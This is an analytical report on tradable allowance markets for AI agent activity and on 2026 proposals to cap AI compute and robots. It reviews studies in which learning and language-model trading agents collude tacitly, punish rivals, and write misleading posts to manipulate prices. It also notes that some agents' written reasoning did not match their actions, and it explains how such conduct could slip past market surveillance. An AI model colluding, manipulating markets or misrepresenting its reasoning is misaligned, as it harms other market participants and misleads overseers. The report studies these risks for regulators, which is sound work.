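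Reserve sales limit how far withholding can raise the price. Suppose the registry can handle 100 million requests and the regulator offers 10 million extra allowances at $24,000 per million. The trader with 60 million would withhold only 10 million, which would raise the price to $24,000 without triggering reserve sales. It would still gain $120,000 a day, so this ceiling barely discourages it. A ceiling of $20,000 would reduce the gain to about $53,000, but the regulator would have to sell extra allowances on many days when nobody was hoarding. The regulator also cannot simply replace whatever a hoarder withholds. If the regulator issued 15 million new allowances and the trader then released its own 15 million, operators could send 105 million requests and the registry would fail.

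Expiry doesn't stop withholding within a period. The trader in the example let 15 million allowances expire every day and still made money.

Use-it-or-lose-it rules go further by taking future allowances away from owners who leave too many unused. Many busy airports apply such a rule to landing slots. Airlines typically have to use a slot at least 80 per cent of the time to keep it, and some have flown nearly empty planes to meet that threshold.

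Pointless activity costs much less for software than for an airline. If a request costs a tenth of a cent to send, the trader could rent some agents and use up its 15 million spare allowances on pointless requests for $15,000. It would still be $120,000 a day better off than if it had sold them all. Operators would face the same price of $27,000, and the registry would have to handle 90 million requests instead of 75 million, a sixth of them useless. The rule would also penalize operators that had become more efficient and so sent fewer requests.

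Requiring holders to offer unused allowances for sale would avoid the pointless requests. The registry could, for example, automatically auction any allowances still unused at three in the afternoon and pass the proceeds to their owners. The trader could then no longer keep them from other operators all day. But an operator that had saved allowances for an evening rush would have to bid to get them back, so the rule would favor operators with steady traffic over those whose busiest hours come late.

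## What fast algorithmic traders add to the risk

Traders could use every tactic in the previous section without a computer. Software might make these tactics more dangerous because it acts faster than people and lets one owner trade through many accounts. It may also learn to collude without an agreement, or to manipulate the market in ways nobody taught it. Regulators of allowance markets have reported on fast trading and on accounts whose owners are hard to identify. The evidence on learned collusion and manipulation comes from simulations of other markets.

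### Speed

Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader can gain by being first. Suppose A has offered a million registry allowances for $18,000 when news arrives that operators want to send 140 million requests that day instead of 120 million. The news raises the allowances' value to $30,000. A trader that accepts the offer before A can withdraw it gains $12,000 at A's expense. Sellers who expect this ask for higher prices or offer fewer allowances at a time, which leaves slower buyers worse off too. Fast trading doesn't change the number of allowances, so the registry still receives no more than 90 million requests.

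High-frequency traders, whose software places and withdraws orders within fractions of a second, are active in Europe's carbon market. ESMA (2022), the EU's financial markets regulator, called the share of algorithmic and high-frequency trading significant. ESMA's latest annual report, *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), gives no figure. It attributes 62 per cent of trading in 2025 to investment firms and banks, but these also include firms that trade for clients at ordinary speed. In 2023, two of the three most active buyers by number of transactions were high-frequency firms, according to ESMA (2024). Trades that combined two or more contracts, usually with different delivery dates, made up 39 per cent of exchange volume that year, and some of those may also have been algorithmic.

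ESMA's *Emission allowances and associated derivatives* (2022) found that the fast firms mainly supplied liquidity by standing ready to buy and sell. They held only small net positions, so they couldn't withhold many allowances.

ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2025* (2025) and the 2026 report found no significant problem with the market's integrity. The German exchange EEX, which runs the auctions, said in 2022 that it had seen no initial suspicion of misconduct in its order books since the EU's market abuse rules took effect. It said this was because bidders in the auctions can't see each other's bids and the market in carbon contracts is so liquid that one trader hardly moves the price. However, about 85 per cent of transactions in the second half of 2021 took place on a Dutch exchange, so EEX's experience covers a small part of the market.

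The registry's market would not have that protection. In 2025, traders in the EU's carbon market, many of them based outside the EU, exchanged contracts for 13.8 billion tonnes of emissions, more than 23 times the number of allowances auctioned. In the registry example, three operators trade 8 million allowances a day.

### Collusion without agreement

Suppose two independent trading firms each hold 30 million of the registry's 90 million allowances. Neither gains by withholding allowances on its own. If each holds back 7.5 million, the price rises from $18,000 to $27,000 per million and both earn more, but each could then earn even more by selling everything while the other holds back.

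| Daily revenue (thousand dollars) | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell everything | 540 | 540 |
| Each holds back 7.5 million | 607.5 | 607.5 |
| Only the second holds back 7.5 million | 675 | 506 |

The first firm gains $67,500 on the day it cheats. If the second firm responds by selling everything too, the first firm earns $67,500 a day less than it would have by cooperating. Two days of this punishment make cheating unprofitable. Competition law forbids firms from agreeing to such a scheme, but it may not apply if their software arrives at one without an agreement.

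*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three other economists, in which programs in a simulated market learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any rival that undercut them. The programs used Q-learning, a method that records how well each action has worked in each situation and gradually favours the best.

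Newer pricing algorithms can learn to collude fairly quickly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two identical firms that saw only market prices and their own profits. Their software could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36 per cent of simulations it learned punishments that made cheating for one round unprofitable. Those 50,000 rounds would take 137 years with one allowance auction a day, but about five weeks with one a minute. Firms could also train their software in a simulation before the market opened.

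Collusive prices can arise without punishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes independent programs that optimize only for the current round but still coordinate, because they learn from random experiments whose results become correlated. In a model of online advertising auctions, such programs divided the market between them.

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found both kinds of collusion among programs that traded a financial asset on private information. Some programs held back because rivals would punish aggressive trading, but this happened only when prices weren't too efficient and private information wasn't too important. Others held back because of a shared learning error, which the economists called "artificial stupidity". A program places a large order, loses money through bad luck, and stops placing large orders before it learns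 that they are usually profitable. This error persisted even in efficient markets.

### Testing for punishment

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, built a test to tell the two kinds apart. They copied a running simulated market, made one agent in the copy cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full. An agent that only maximised its current profit would also follow a cut part of the way, so Tran and Yu looked for a larger response and checked whether the cut had lost money for the agent that made it.

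In a pricing game, Q-learning programs punished a rival that cut its price, which supports Calvano's finding. They responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the rival lost money. In a trading game, similar programs went 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, but a program that traded more aggressively profited, and its rival didn't react. Tran and Yu traced this to the learning error that Dou and his colleagues had identified.

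They also trained small language models to set prices. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to keep its price high when trained against a rival that copied its last price. Two copies of this model, competing with each other, earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. Neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10 per cent, so the cut was profitable. When trained against a rival that often undercut it, the model learned to match price cuts. Two copies of that version earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, but a 10 per cent cut lost money. The copies enforced high prices this way in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

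Language models that Tran and Yu instructed but didn't train rarely punished, and none did so in the trading game unless told to. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Some models kept prices high because they stuck to round numbers or fixed rules that didn't depend on market conditions.

If two firms at the registry withhold allowances out of habit, either can profit by selling more, so a firm that improves its software will undermine the high price. But the high price can last if each firm punishes the other for selling more. Punishment may be more likely when competing firms use copies of the same model, as in the four training runs.

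These experiments do not rule out more capable collusion. None of the language models learned unaided to wage the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, although Q-learning programs learned to do so in 49 of 50 runs with 30 times as much experience. Tran and Yu trained language models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn to wage a price war. Their trading game also left out stocks of unsold assets, which a hoarder of allowances uses.

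### Shared errors and visible limits

A market can work well even with naive traders if their mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that traders using the same model or similar training data may all make the same mistake. At the registry, operators whose agents shared a wrong forecast might all save allowances for the same busy evening, which would raise the price as much as deliberate withholding would.

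A published number can also draw agents towards the same choice. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of 100 units of computing. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and made one request. The system reduced any request above 30 units to 30, and if the total still exceeded 100, it shared the pool in proportion to the requests. The agents knew about the limit of 30 in only one of the experiment's two versions.

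The table counts the decisions in which an agent that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30.

| Goal given to the agents | Hidden cap | Visible cap | Visible cap and an instruction to request only what the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Maximise own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Abdullah X also tested congestion pricing, but compared its efficiency with the caps' for only one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, and only after seeing the results. Under the total-welfare goal, efficiency averaged 0.825 with no cap, 0.958 with a hidden cap, 0.903 with a visible one and 0.968 with congestion pricing. Without a cap, the same model scored higher, at 0.997, when told to pursue its own payoff. Some agents told to maximise total welfare had each requested enough for the whole group, and together they asked for far too much.

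This result is very weak evidence about trading. The agents made one request each, with no allowances to buy, save or sell, and in the capped versions they faced no penalty for asking too much. Even with a visible cap, about 94 per cent of decisions under the total-welfare goal were for a number other than 30. At most, the result is a reason to check whether agents treat a published holding limit as a target.

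### Discovering how to move the price

Software can learn by trial and error to exploit a dominant position. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) simulated the British electricity market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. One company, or a group that acted as a single bidder, learned what to bid, while the others bid their running costs.

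With bids limited to £600 per megawatt-hour, average prices stayed between £70 and £100 as long as the learning bidder controlled less than about 35 per cent of capacity. Above that share, they rose to between £170 and £220. Kell and colleagues also reported that prices rose by about 25 per cent starting at around 11 per cent of capacity, but suggested that randomness in the training might explain differences in this lower range. When they limited bids to £150, prices stayed between about £60 and £80 whatever the bidder's size.

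Each group in the study acted as one bidder, so the results show software exploiting its size rather than rivals learning to cooperate. The study also used the average market price as a stand-in for the bidder's profit, which may have made high bids look more attractive than they were.

A price limit would work less well for allowances under a hard cap. Suppose nobody may sell registry allowances for more than $24,000 per million. On a day when operators want to send 140 million requests, they would try to buy 100 million allowances at that price, but only 90 million exist. Some operators would go without, and the allowances might go to those with the fastest software instead of those that needed them most.

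Software can also learn to mislead other traders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund in a simulated market. A learning trader chose what to buy or sell and how optimistic its social media posts, written by a language model, should sound. A second trader traded on the tone of those posts and others. The first trader's only objective was to maximise a reward that depended on the value of its portfolio.

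The learning trader's average profit rose by 50 per cent, from about $533 to $803 a trial, when it could post. It earned more on seven of the nine securities, and the other trader's average loss grew by 14 per cent. Some of this gain may be chance, because profits varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation above $1,000 for eight of the nine securities. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of data that the learning trader had learned from, and the other trader couldn't learn to distrust the posts. In earlier work, Byrd had found that a learning trader can discover spoofing by accident. Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand.

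A trader with registry allowances to sell could profit in the same way from false rumours that the regulator was about to lower the cap. Kolstad and Wolak suspected another tactic in RECLAIM, where power companies may have overpaid for a few credits to justify higher electricity bids. Software rewarded for its combined profit in two markets might find a tactic like this without anyone looking for it. Nobody has yet shown software doing so in an allowance market.

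### One owner with many accounts

An owner with several accounts can get around a holding limit and also trade with itself to create a false price. Suppose the registry publishes the simple average of all trades, and an ordinary day has 100 trades at $18,000 per million allowances. If an owner then makes 25 trades between its own accounts, each for a thousand allowances, at $36,000 per million, the published average rises by a fifth, to $21,600. The owner loses only fees, because it is paying itself, and it profits if it holds contracts that pay more when the average rises.

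Weighting the average by volume would defeat this trick. If the ordinary trades covered 8 million allowances, the 25 false trades would raise the average by only 0.3 per cent. To raise it further, the owner would have to trade much larger amounts with itself, which a regulator could notice more easily.

Europe's regulators still have trouble telling who owns which account. ESMA has repeatedly asked for wider use of legal entity identifiers, standard codes for companies, in the registry that records carbon allowances. In 2025 it called the lack of these codes a key challenge. A year later it reported limited progress and recommended making them compulsory for all trading accounts. Poor identification would make it harder to detect an owner using multiple accounts to manipulate the market, though these reports don't show that this has happened.

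### Frequent batch auctions

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price. Being a thousandth of a second faster than a rival would then rarely matter. In the earlier example, A would usually have time to withdraw its offer after the news arrived. If it didn't, several traders would bid for the allowances, and competition would push the price towards $30,000, so A would receive most of the gain.

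Operators at the registry could tolerate longer intervals between auctions. B uses about 21,500 allowances a minute, worth about $390, so it would need only a small stock to keep working if auctions were held once a minute.

Longer intervals between auctions would also make collusion harder to sustain, because a firm that stops colluding keeps its advantage until its rival can respond. In the two-firm example, that advantage is worth $67,500 with one auction a day but only about $47 with one a minute. Auctions every tenth of a second would end the race for speed but still let firms punish each other almost at once.

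Batch auctions neither stop a large holder from withholding allowances nor guarantee honest bids. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* shows that strategy-proof rules, under which honest bidding is always best, can withstand programs that begin to coordinate. A uniform-price auction isn't strategy-proof for a large buyer, which can lower the price of all the allowances it buys by asking for fewer. Europe's carbon auctions already use sealed bids and a uniform price, so batch trading would extend a familiar method to the secondary market.

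### Restricting who may trade

A regulator could allow only operators that must surrender allowances to trade them. This would exclude firms that trade purely for profit, but not an operator that hoards allowances, such as A in the previous section. A trading firm might also qualify by running one agent that sent one request, so the rule would need a minimum level of activity.

European experience suggests that the restriction could hurt companies with obligations. Firms without obligations of their own bought 77 per cent of the allowances auctioned in 2025, though many of these firms belonged to companies with obligations or bought on their behalf. Ten bidders bought almost 90 per cent. Only 47 firms took part in the auctions, although the carbon market covers more than 10,000 installations. ESMA attributes the low number of bidders partly to limited expertise and to companies that buy rarely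 or in small amounts. ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* adds that financial firms help companies with obligations to obtain allowances and manage the risk of price changes.

Defenders of fast traders similarly argue that their competition to buy and sell narrows the spread, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. At the registry, this benefit would be small. If dealers bought allowances at $17,800 per million and sold them at $18,200, the spread on 8 million allowances would cost operators $3,200 a day. Halving it would save them $1,600. Being able to trade at all saves them $180,000 a day, so even a slow dealer is valuable if operators would otherwise struggle to find each other.

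Requiring one account per verified owner would exclude fewer useful traders. It would also cost less at the registry than in Europe's carbon market, because the regulator already has to know which operator is behind each request. Trading firms that send no requests would need separate checks, including on who owns them. The rule would make holding limits enforceable and expose trades between accounts with the same owner, but it would do nothing about independent firms whose software learned to collude.

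### Surveillance

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, searches carbon trading data automatically. When the price moves without an obvious explanation, its system looks for traders that had large market shares and departed from their usual behaviour. It also ranks traders by their theoretical profits to find those that repeatedly beat the average. Staff then review the results, since neither a large share nor a high profit proves misconduct.

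Such a system might catch a trader that occasionally spread false rumours. It would probably miss two firms that had each held back 7.5 million allowances every day since the market opened, because neither would have departed from its usual behaviour. Unlike BaFin, the registry's regulator could compare each operator's allowances with its requests at any moment.

Trading records alone may not show whether firms punish each other. In Tran and Yu's experiments, the pair of agents that matched price cuts and the pair that ignored them charged the same high price in nearly every round, so the data contained no cuts to study. The agents' written reasoning was also unreliable, since several models wrote about price wars or retaliation but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

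A regulator could instead require firms to submit their trading software for testing in a copy of the market. There, the regulator could make one program sell more and watch how the others responded. Tran and Yu suggest such a replica for agents that a regulator can't copy while they are running. This test can miss strategies that punish only large or repeated cheating, so the regulator would need to vary how much more the program sells and for how long. Firms would also have to resubmit software that continued to learn after the test.

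## Published proposals for capping AI compute and robots

Three proposals from 2026 would apply cap and trade to AI. They would limit the electricity, computing, chips or robots behind agents' activity, but not the activity itself, such as the requests agents send or the complaints they file.

In January, Bornstein and Bedi proposed tradable allowances for running AI models, and they revised the proposal in May. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February, proposed permits for training the most powerful models. In July, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments limit the growth of chips and robots. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

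| | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Efficient AI, lower emissions, income for small companies | Safer training and money for countries that can't yet audit AI | A less abrupt economic upheaval, with a share of the proceeds for citizens |
| Unit | Power used to run models for customers | Computing used in high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Robots and AI chips |
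| Cap | The sum of what the formula gives each company | A total that the regulator sets for each period | Fourfold growth a year |
| First allocation | Free, by benchmark | Auction | Auction |
| Enforcement | Heavy penalties for overuse | Random audits and escalating penalties | Monitored industrial zones |

### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi object that companies improve AI mainly by using more computing power, which raises emissions and shuts out universities and small firms. They would cap inference but not training, because they think a cap on training would damage research. Agents run on inference, so this proposal comes closest to limiting their activity. However, it covers only inference for customers, so a company might need no allowances for agents that work on its own research.

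The scheme applies to companies that use more than a set amount of computing. Each receives

A = O × B × C

allowances free. O is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure in computing operations. B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation. C is an assistance factor, which the regulator can adjust for each company, for example to penalise one that burns fossil fuels, broke the previous year's limit or behaved as a monopolist. If a company's own chips need E watts per operation, its allowances let it run A/E operations before it trades.

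Suppose two companies each ran 100 units of computing last year. One used 0.8 units of power per unit of computing and the other used 1.2, for a total of 200 units of power. If the regulator sets the benchmark at 0.8 and C at 1, each company receives 80 allowances. The efficient company can continue as before. The other has to buy allowances, improve its equipment or cut its computing to about 67 units. Total power use falls by a fifth, to 160 units.

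The formula does much less to limit computing. Suppose the second company catches up, and then new chips halve the power that both need, to 0.4 units. The same 160 allowances now permit 400 units of computing instead of 200. The next year the regulator lowers the benchmark to 0.4, but recorded output has doubled, so the companies again receive 160 allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the falling benchmark to reduce the number of operations. But before trading, a company can run O × C × B/E operations, and B falls because E does, so the number of operations need not fall.

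Total power can also rise. A third company might grow outside the scheme until it crossed the threshold with 50 units of computing. At a benchmark of 0.4, it would receive 20 allowances, raising the total from 160 to 180. To hold the total fixed, the regulator would have to scale down everyone's allocation whenever the sum exceeded the cap. Because O depends on recent computing, the formula also rewards companies for running more of it, which is the subsidy that updating creates.

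Newcomers benefit from needing no allowances while they are small, but they also receive none to sell, which undercuts the hope that small, efficient companies will earn money from the market. Above the threshold, allocations grow with company size, so a large efficient company would have far more to sell than a small one. Universities would get no allowances unless they ran models for customers on a large scale.

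Companies could bank unused allowances for later years, when better chips and algorithms would let each one run more agents.

### Testing the equilibrium model

Bornstein and Bedi support their proposal with a small model. A company that runs x operations suffers a performance loss of 1/xᵏ, which shrinks as x grows, and pays a for each operation. The constant k describes how quickly more computing improves performance. Without a cap, the company chooses x to make

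−1/xᵏ − ax

as large as possible. It stops when one more operation improves performance by exactly what it costs, which happens at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme, the company has enough allowances for F operations and can trade them at a price of b per operation. Each operation it runs now costs a plus the b it could have earned by selling the allowance, so it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

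This is smaller whenever b is above zero. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that the scheme provably reduces computing and can also leave companies better off.

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company runs 10 operations without the scheme and scores −0.2. Under the scheme, if b is also 0.01, it runs 7.07. If it received allowances for 10 operations, it sells the 2.93 it doesn't use and its score rises to −0.183, so it gains from cutting its computing.

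But the model assumes the price instead of deriving it from supply and demand. If every company is like this one, they all want to sell 2.93 allowances and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero, each company runs 10 operations, and the scheme changes nothing. For identical companies, the price that balances the market is

b = k/F^(k+1) − a,

or zero if that is negative. If each receives allowances for only 8 operations, the price is about 0.0056. Computing falls by a fifth, and every company's score drops to −0.205, slightly worse than without the scheme.

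Companies that differ can trade allowances, and some can come out ahead. As a group they can't, because one company's income from allowances is another's expense, and each had already chosen the amount of computing that suited it best. The size of the cap determines how much computing is cut. The scheme could still be worthwhile, because the case for it rests on lower emissions, which the model leaves out. The model also treats each company's efficiency as fixed, so it doesn't show that the scheme would achieve its main purpose of making companies more efficient.

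Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that regulation may slow growth and burden small firms most. They cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, before certification and other costs. They also recognise that some governments see unrestricted AI development as a matter of national security.

### Training permits weighted by risk

Christoph observes that cloud companies already meter computing and bill for it by the hour, whereas judging what a model can do is partly subjective. A regulator would use computing thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the computing available for them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computing than one with weak safeguards.

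Suppose two developers each plan a run of 40 units of computing and a permit costs $5 million. Evaluators give the first a multiplier of 0.75 and the second 1.5.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing planned (units) | 40 | 40 |
| Risk multiplier | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 30 | 60 |
| Cost ($ million) | 150 | 300 |

If the second developer could lower its multiplier to 0.75 with better security and testing, it would save $150 million, so it would make any improvement that achieved this for less. Christoph wants this effect, which turns safety from a public-relations claim into a cost firms can reduce.

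The same $150 million gives the developer a reason to pressure its evaluators. The evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before the new model existed, so they would be judging the developer's record and plans.

The weights also affect total computing. Suppose the regulator issues 90 permits, just enough for both runs. If the second developer improves, its run needs 30 fewer permits, which would cover another 40 units of computing at a multiplier of 0.75. Total computing then rises from 80 units to 120. That is sensible if three careful runs are no more dangerous than one careful run and one careless one. To limit computing itself, a regulator would need a second, unweighted cap.

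Christoph says that "compute is not harm" and treats permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Christoph also concedes that a regulator would struggle to define high-stakes runs and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. If the threshold were 10 units, for example, a developer might try to replace a run of 40 with five runs of eight. Monitoring could become a way for governments to spy on private research. Carbon markets also took years to calibrate, after regulators issued too many allowances and accepted questionable offsets. Christoph answers that bank regulators face similar problems when they require more capital against riskier assets, and that imperfect prices work better than none.

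A newcomer could buy permits at auction like anyone else, and the revenue would pay for audits and safety work in countries that lack them. The article doesn't discuss banking permits or limiting how many one developer may hold. Both would matter because, as Christoph notes, only a handful of firms develop the most advanced models, and one of them could gain a great deal by buying permits to keep a rival from training.

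The scheme also covers only training, so once a developer has paid for its permits, operators can run any number of agents on the finished model.

### Growth limits in Plan A

Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in every field, then arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the scenario has six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, and they were still revising it in September.

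In the plan, caps on chips and robots come later, once AI-run industry is growing so fast that governments fear the disruption. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the caps aren't among the plan's core principles.

Under the plan that a reviewer quotes in *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor them as they monitor data centres, and limit the production of robots and computing to fourfold growth a year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Permits cost around $200,000 per robot. According to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits, so newcomers can bid on the same terms as incumbents.

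Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the caps limit growth to "about one doubling a year". He was probably referring to the whole economy, whereas the fourfold limit, which equals two doublings a year, applies to the production of robots and chips. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 and a little over 80 per cent in 2033, which is close to one doubling. It grows more slowly than the number of robots because AIs and robots still do only about a fifth of all work in 2032.

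Growth in computing also slows later. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the scenario in which the world's stock of AI computing grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 26 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040, so its fastest growth in the later period is also one doubling a year.

A growth limit restrains agents only loosely. If computing quadrupled each year and algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months, as in the training estimate mentioned earlier, agents could do about ten times as much work each year. Plan A would slow progress in algorithms, so the actual increase would be smaller, but a registry with a fixed capacity would still fail quickly.

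Plan A's robot cap may not restrain anyone by 2032. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, which implies that current output is around 17,000. At fourfold growth it would take almost six years to reach 60 million a year. Epoch AI infers from the most comparable cases that output of mature types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months, or grow at most 2.3-fold a year. At the fastest of these rates, annual humanoid output would reach about 2.5 million after six years. Epoch AI is unsure whether these cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. If they are a fair guide, the cap would matter only if AI sped up manufacturing well beyond these projections, as the plan predicts, or if the cap counted many machines besides humanoids.

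### What the robot permits would raise

Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* proposes paying most of the money from robot and computing permits to American adults as a dividend. At $200,000 each, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, roughly half of America's annual output in 2026. The dividend would start at $45,000 per person in 2032, or $12.2 trillion for about 270 million adults.

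Whether the robot permits alone could pay for this depends on how often owners have to buy them, and the $200,000 permit has no stated duration. The comparison below assumes that the cap counts all robots in use and that their number has grown from 20 million to 80 million during the year.

| | Owners pay every year | Owners pay once, for new robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots paid for in 2032 (millions) | 80 | 60 |
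| Revenue ($ trillion) | 16 | 12 |
| Left after the dividend ($ trillion) | 3.8 | −0.2 |

Benzinga also reports payments averaging $1,200 a year to about 4 billion adults in other countries, excluding China. These payments add $4.8 trillion. If the same fees covered them, computing permits would have to raise about $1 trillion if robot permits are annual, or $190 for each of the 5 billion H100-equivalents. If robot permits are one-off, computing permits would have to raise about $5 trillion. Both amounts seem possible in an economy like the scenario's.

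The choice between one-off and annual permits matters more later on. The dividend reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the authors, describes it as $1 million a year. One-off permits are a poor way to fund an annual payment because they bring in money only while the number of robots is growing. If that number quadruples in a year, three-quarters of all robots are less than a year old, but at 26 per cent growth only about a fifth are. Annual permits would keep producing revenue even if growth stopped.

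How long a permit lasts also determines whether its price is plausible. A robot that worked around the clock would have to earn $23 an hour to cover an annual permit. If its owner paid only once and the robot lasted five years, less than $5 an hour would be enough. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expected permits to cost more than $200,000, given how much the scenario assumes robots can do.

The authors are confident that AI will transform the economy but not confident in these amounts, which come from their own economic model. Hamamoto adds that in the scenario, automation makes most goods very cheap while land becomes more expensive, so a $1 million dividend wouldn't buy everything it would today.

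### Dividing the cap and counting robots

The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide it between the United States and China. Equal shares per person would give China about four robots for every American one, but the reviewer thinks this would still reduce China's lead, so China might refuse. The United States would object to shares based on the number of robots each country already had, because this form of grandfathering would favor China.

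*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds the same gap in the agreement as a whole, objecting that Plan A explains in detail how each country could punish the other but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping argue by telephone about whether to ban a risky training method, and threaten each other until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without a procedure for such disputes.

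A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. The co-author thought even a deal that left countries to bargain case by case would be better than no deal. That may be true of a ban on a training method, which countries only have to accept or reject, but a cap with tradable permits can't start until they have agreed on numbers.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. At $200,000 a permit, a manufacturer could save $1.4 million by mounting eight arms on one frame instead of building eight machines. Regulators could weight robots by the work they can do, but then each new robot model would need a rating.

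The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. The danger they pose if the deal breaks down is small at first and grows with their number. But the reviewer expects a large shock to employment around 2031, before the cap takes effect, and fears that American parties would split over the cap, with Democrats wanting a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a generous one to create wealth.

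### Secret projects and surveillance

A cap on chips covers only those that inspectors can find. In Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the rules apply to everyone with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing. Hamamoto puts that threshold at about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. Inspectors can't trace around 1 per cent of sales, but they later use satellite images to find half of the missing chips. For the rest, governments offer cash and an amnesty.

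That leaves about 1.4 million H100-equivalents with unknown owners, enough for a serious project in 2030. But by 2034 the world has 60 billion, and the hidden chips are only 0.002 per cent of the total. The proposal relies on this growth to deal with secret projects, since a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

A cap on compute is weaker if someone discovers a way to build powerful AI with little of it. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* surveys the main objections to the plan. In a LessWrong discussion of that survey, one commenter asked about a secret project that developed a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than the leading models have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A obviously makes them more likely.

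Ordinary consumer chips are another possible source of hidden computing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A doesn't regulate these chips unless production is on track to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then apply a separate cap-and-trade scheme to them, have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI, or cap only the chips that haven't been redesigned.

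The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is more worried about what inspectors would see. Plan A gives governments physical access to the data passing through AI data centres and limits how much computing may serve customers without keeping their queries. Worldwide, only 100,000 H100-equivalents may offer full privacy, and another 100 million may offer it with some probability. In 2034, full privacy would cover about 1/600,000 of all computing. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be a greater danger under every alternative except a complete halt.

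A cap on computing doesn't itself require such access. A meter can count operations without recording what they are for, just as an electricity meter doesn't record which appliances a household uses. Plan A requires more information because it also forbids certain kinds of training.

### Computing built up before a breakdown

Plan A restrains software progress while the stock of chips keeps growing. This growth makes hidden chips unimportant, but it also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson compares the stock to dry tinder, because if the deal collapsed, countries could use all of it to race towards superintelligence by having AI improve AI.

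Davidson calculates that total computing would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The scenario estimates that ten times as much computing makes this self-improvement about five times as fast. It would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

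One proposal for enforcing a deal between the United States and China is called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them permission to run. If either country broke the deal, both would lose the computing capacity they had added since the deal began.

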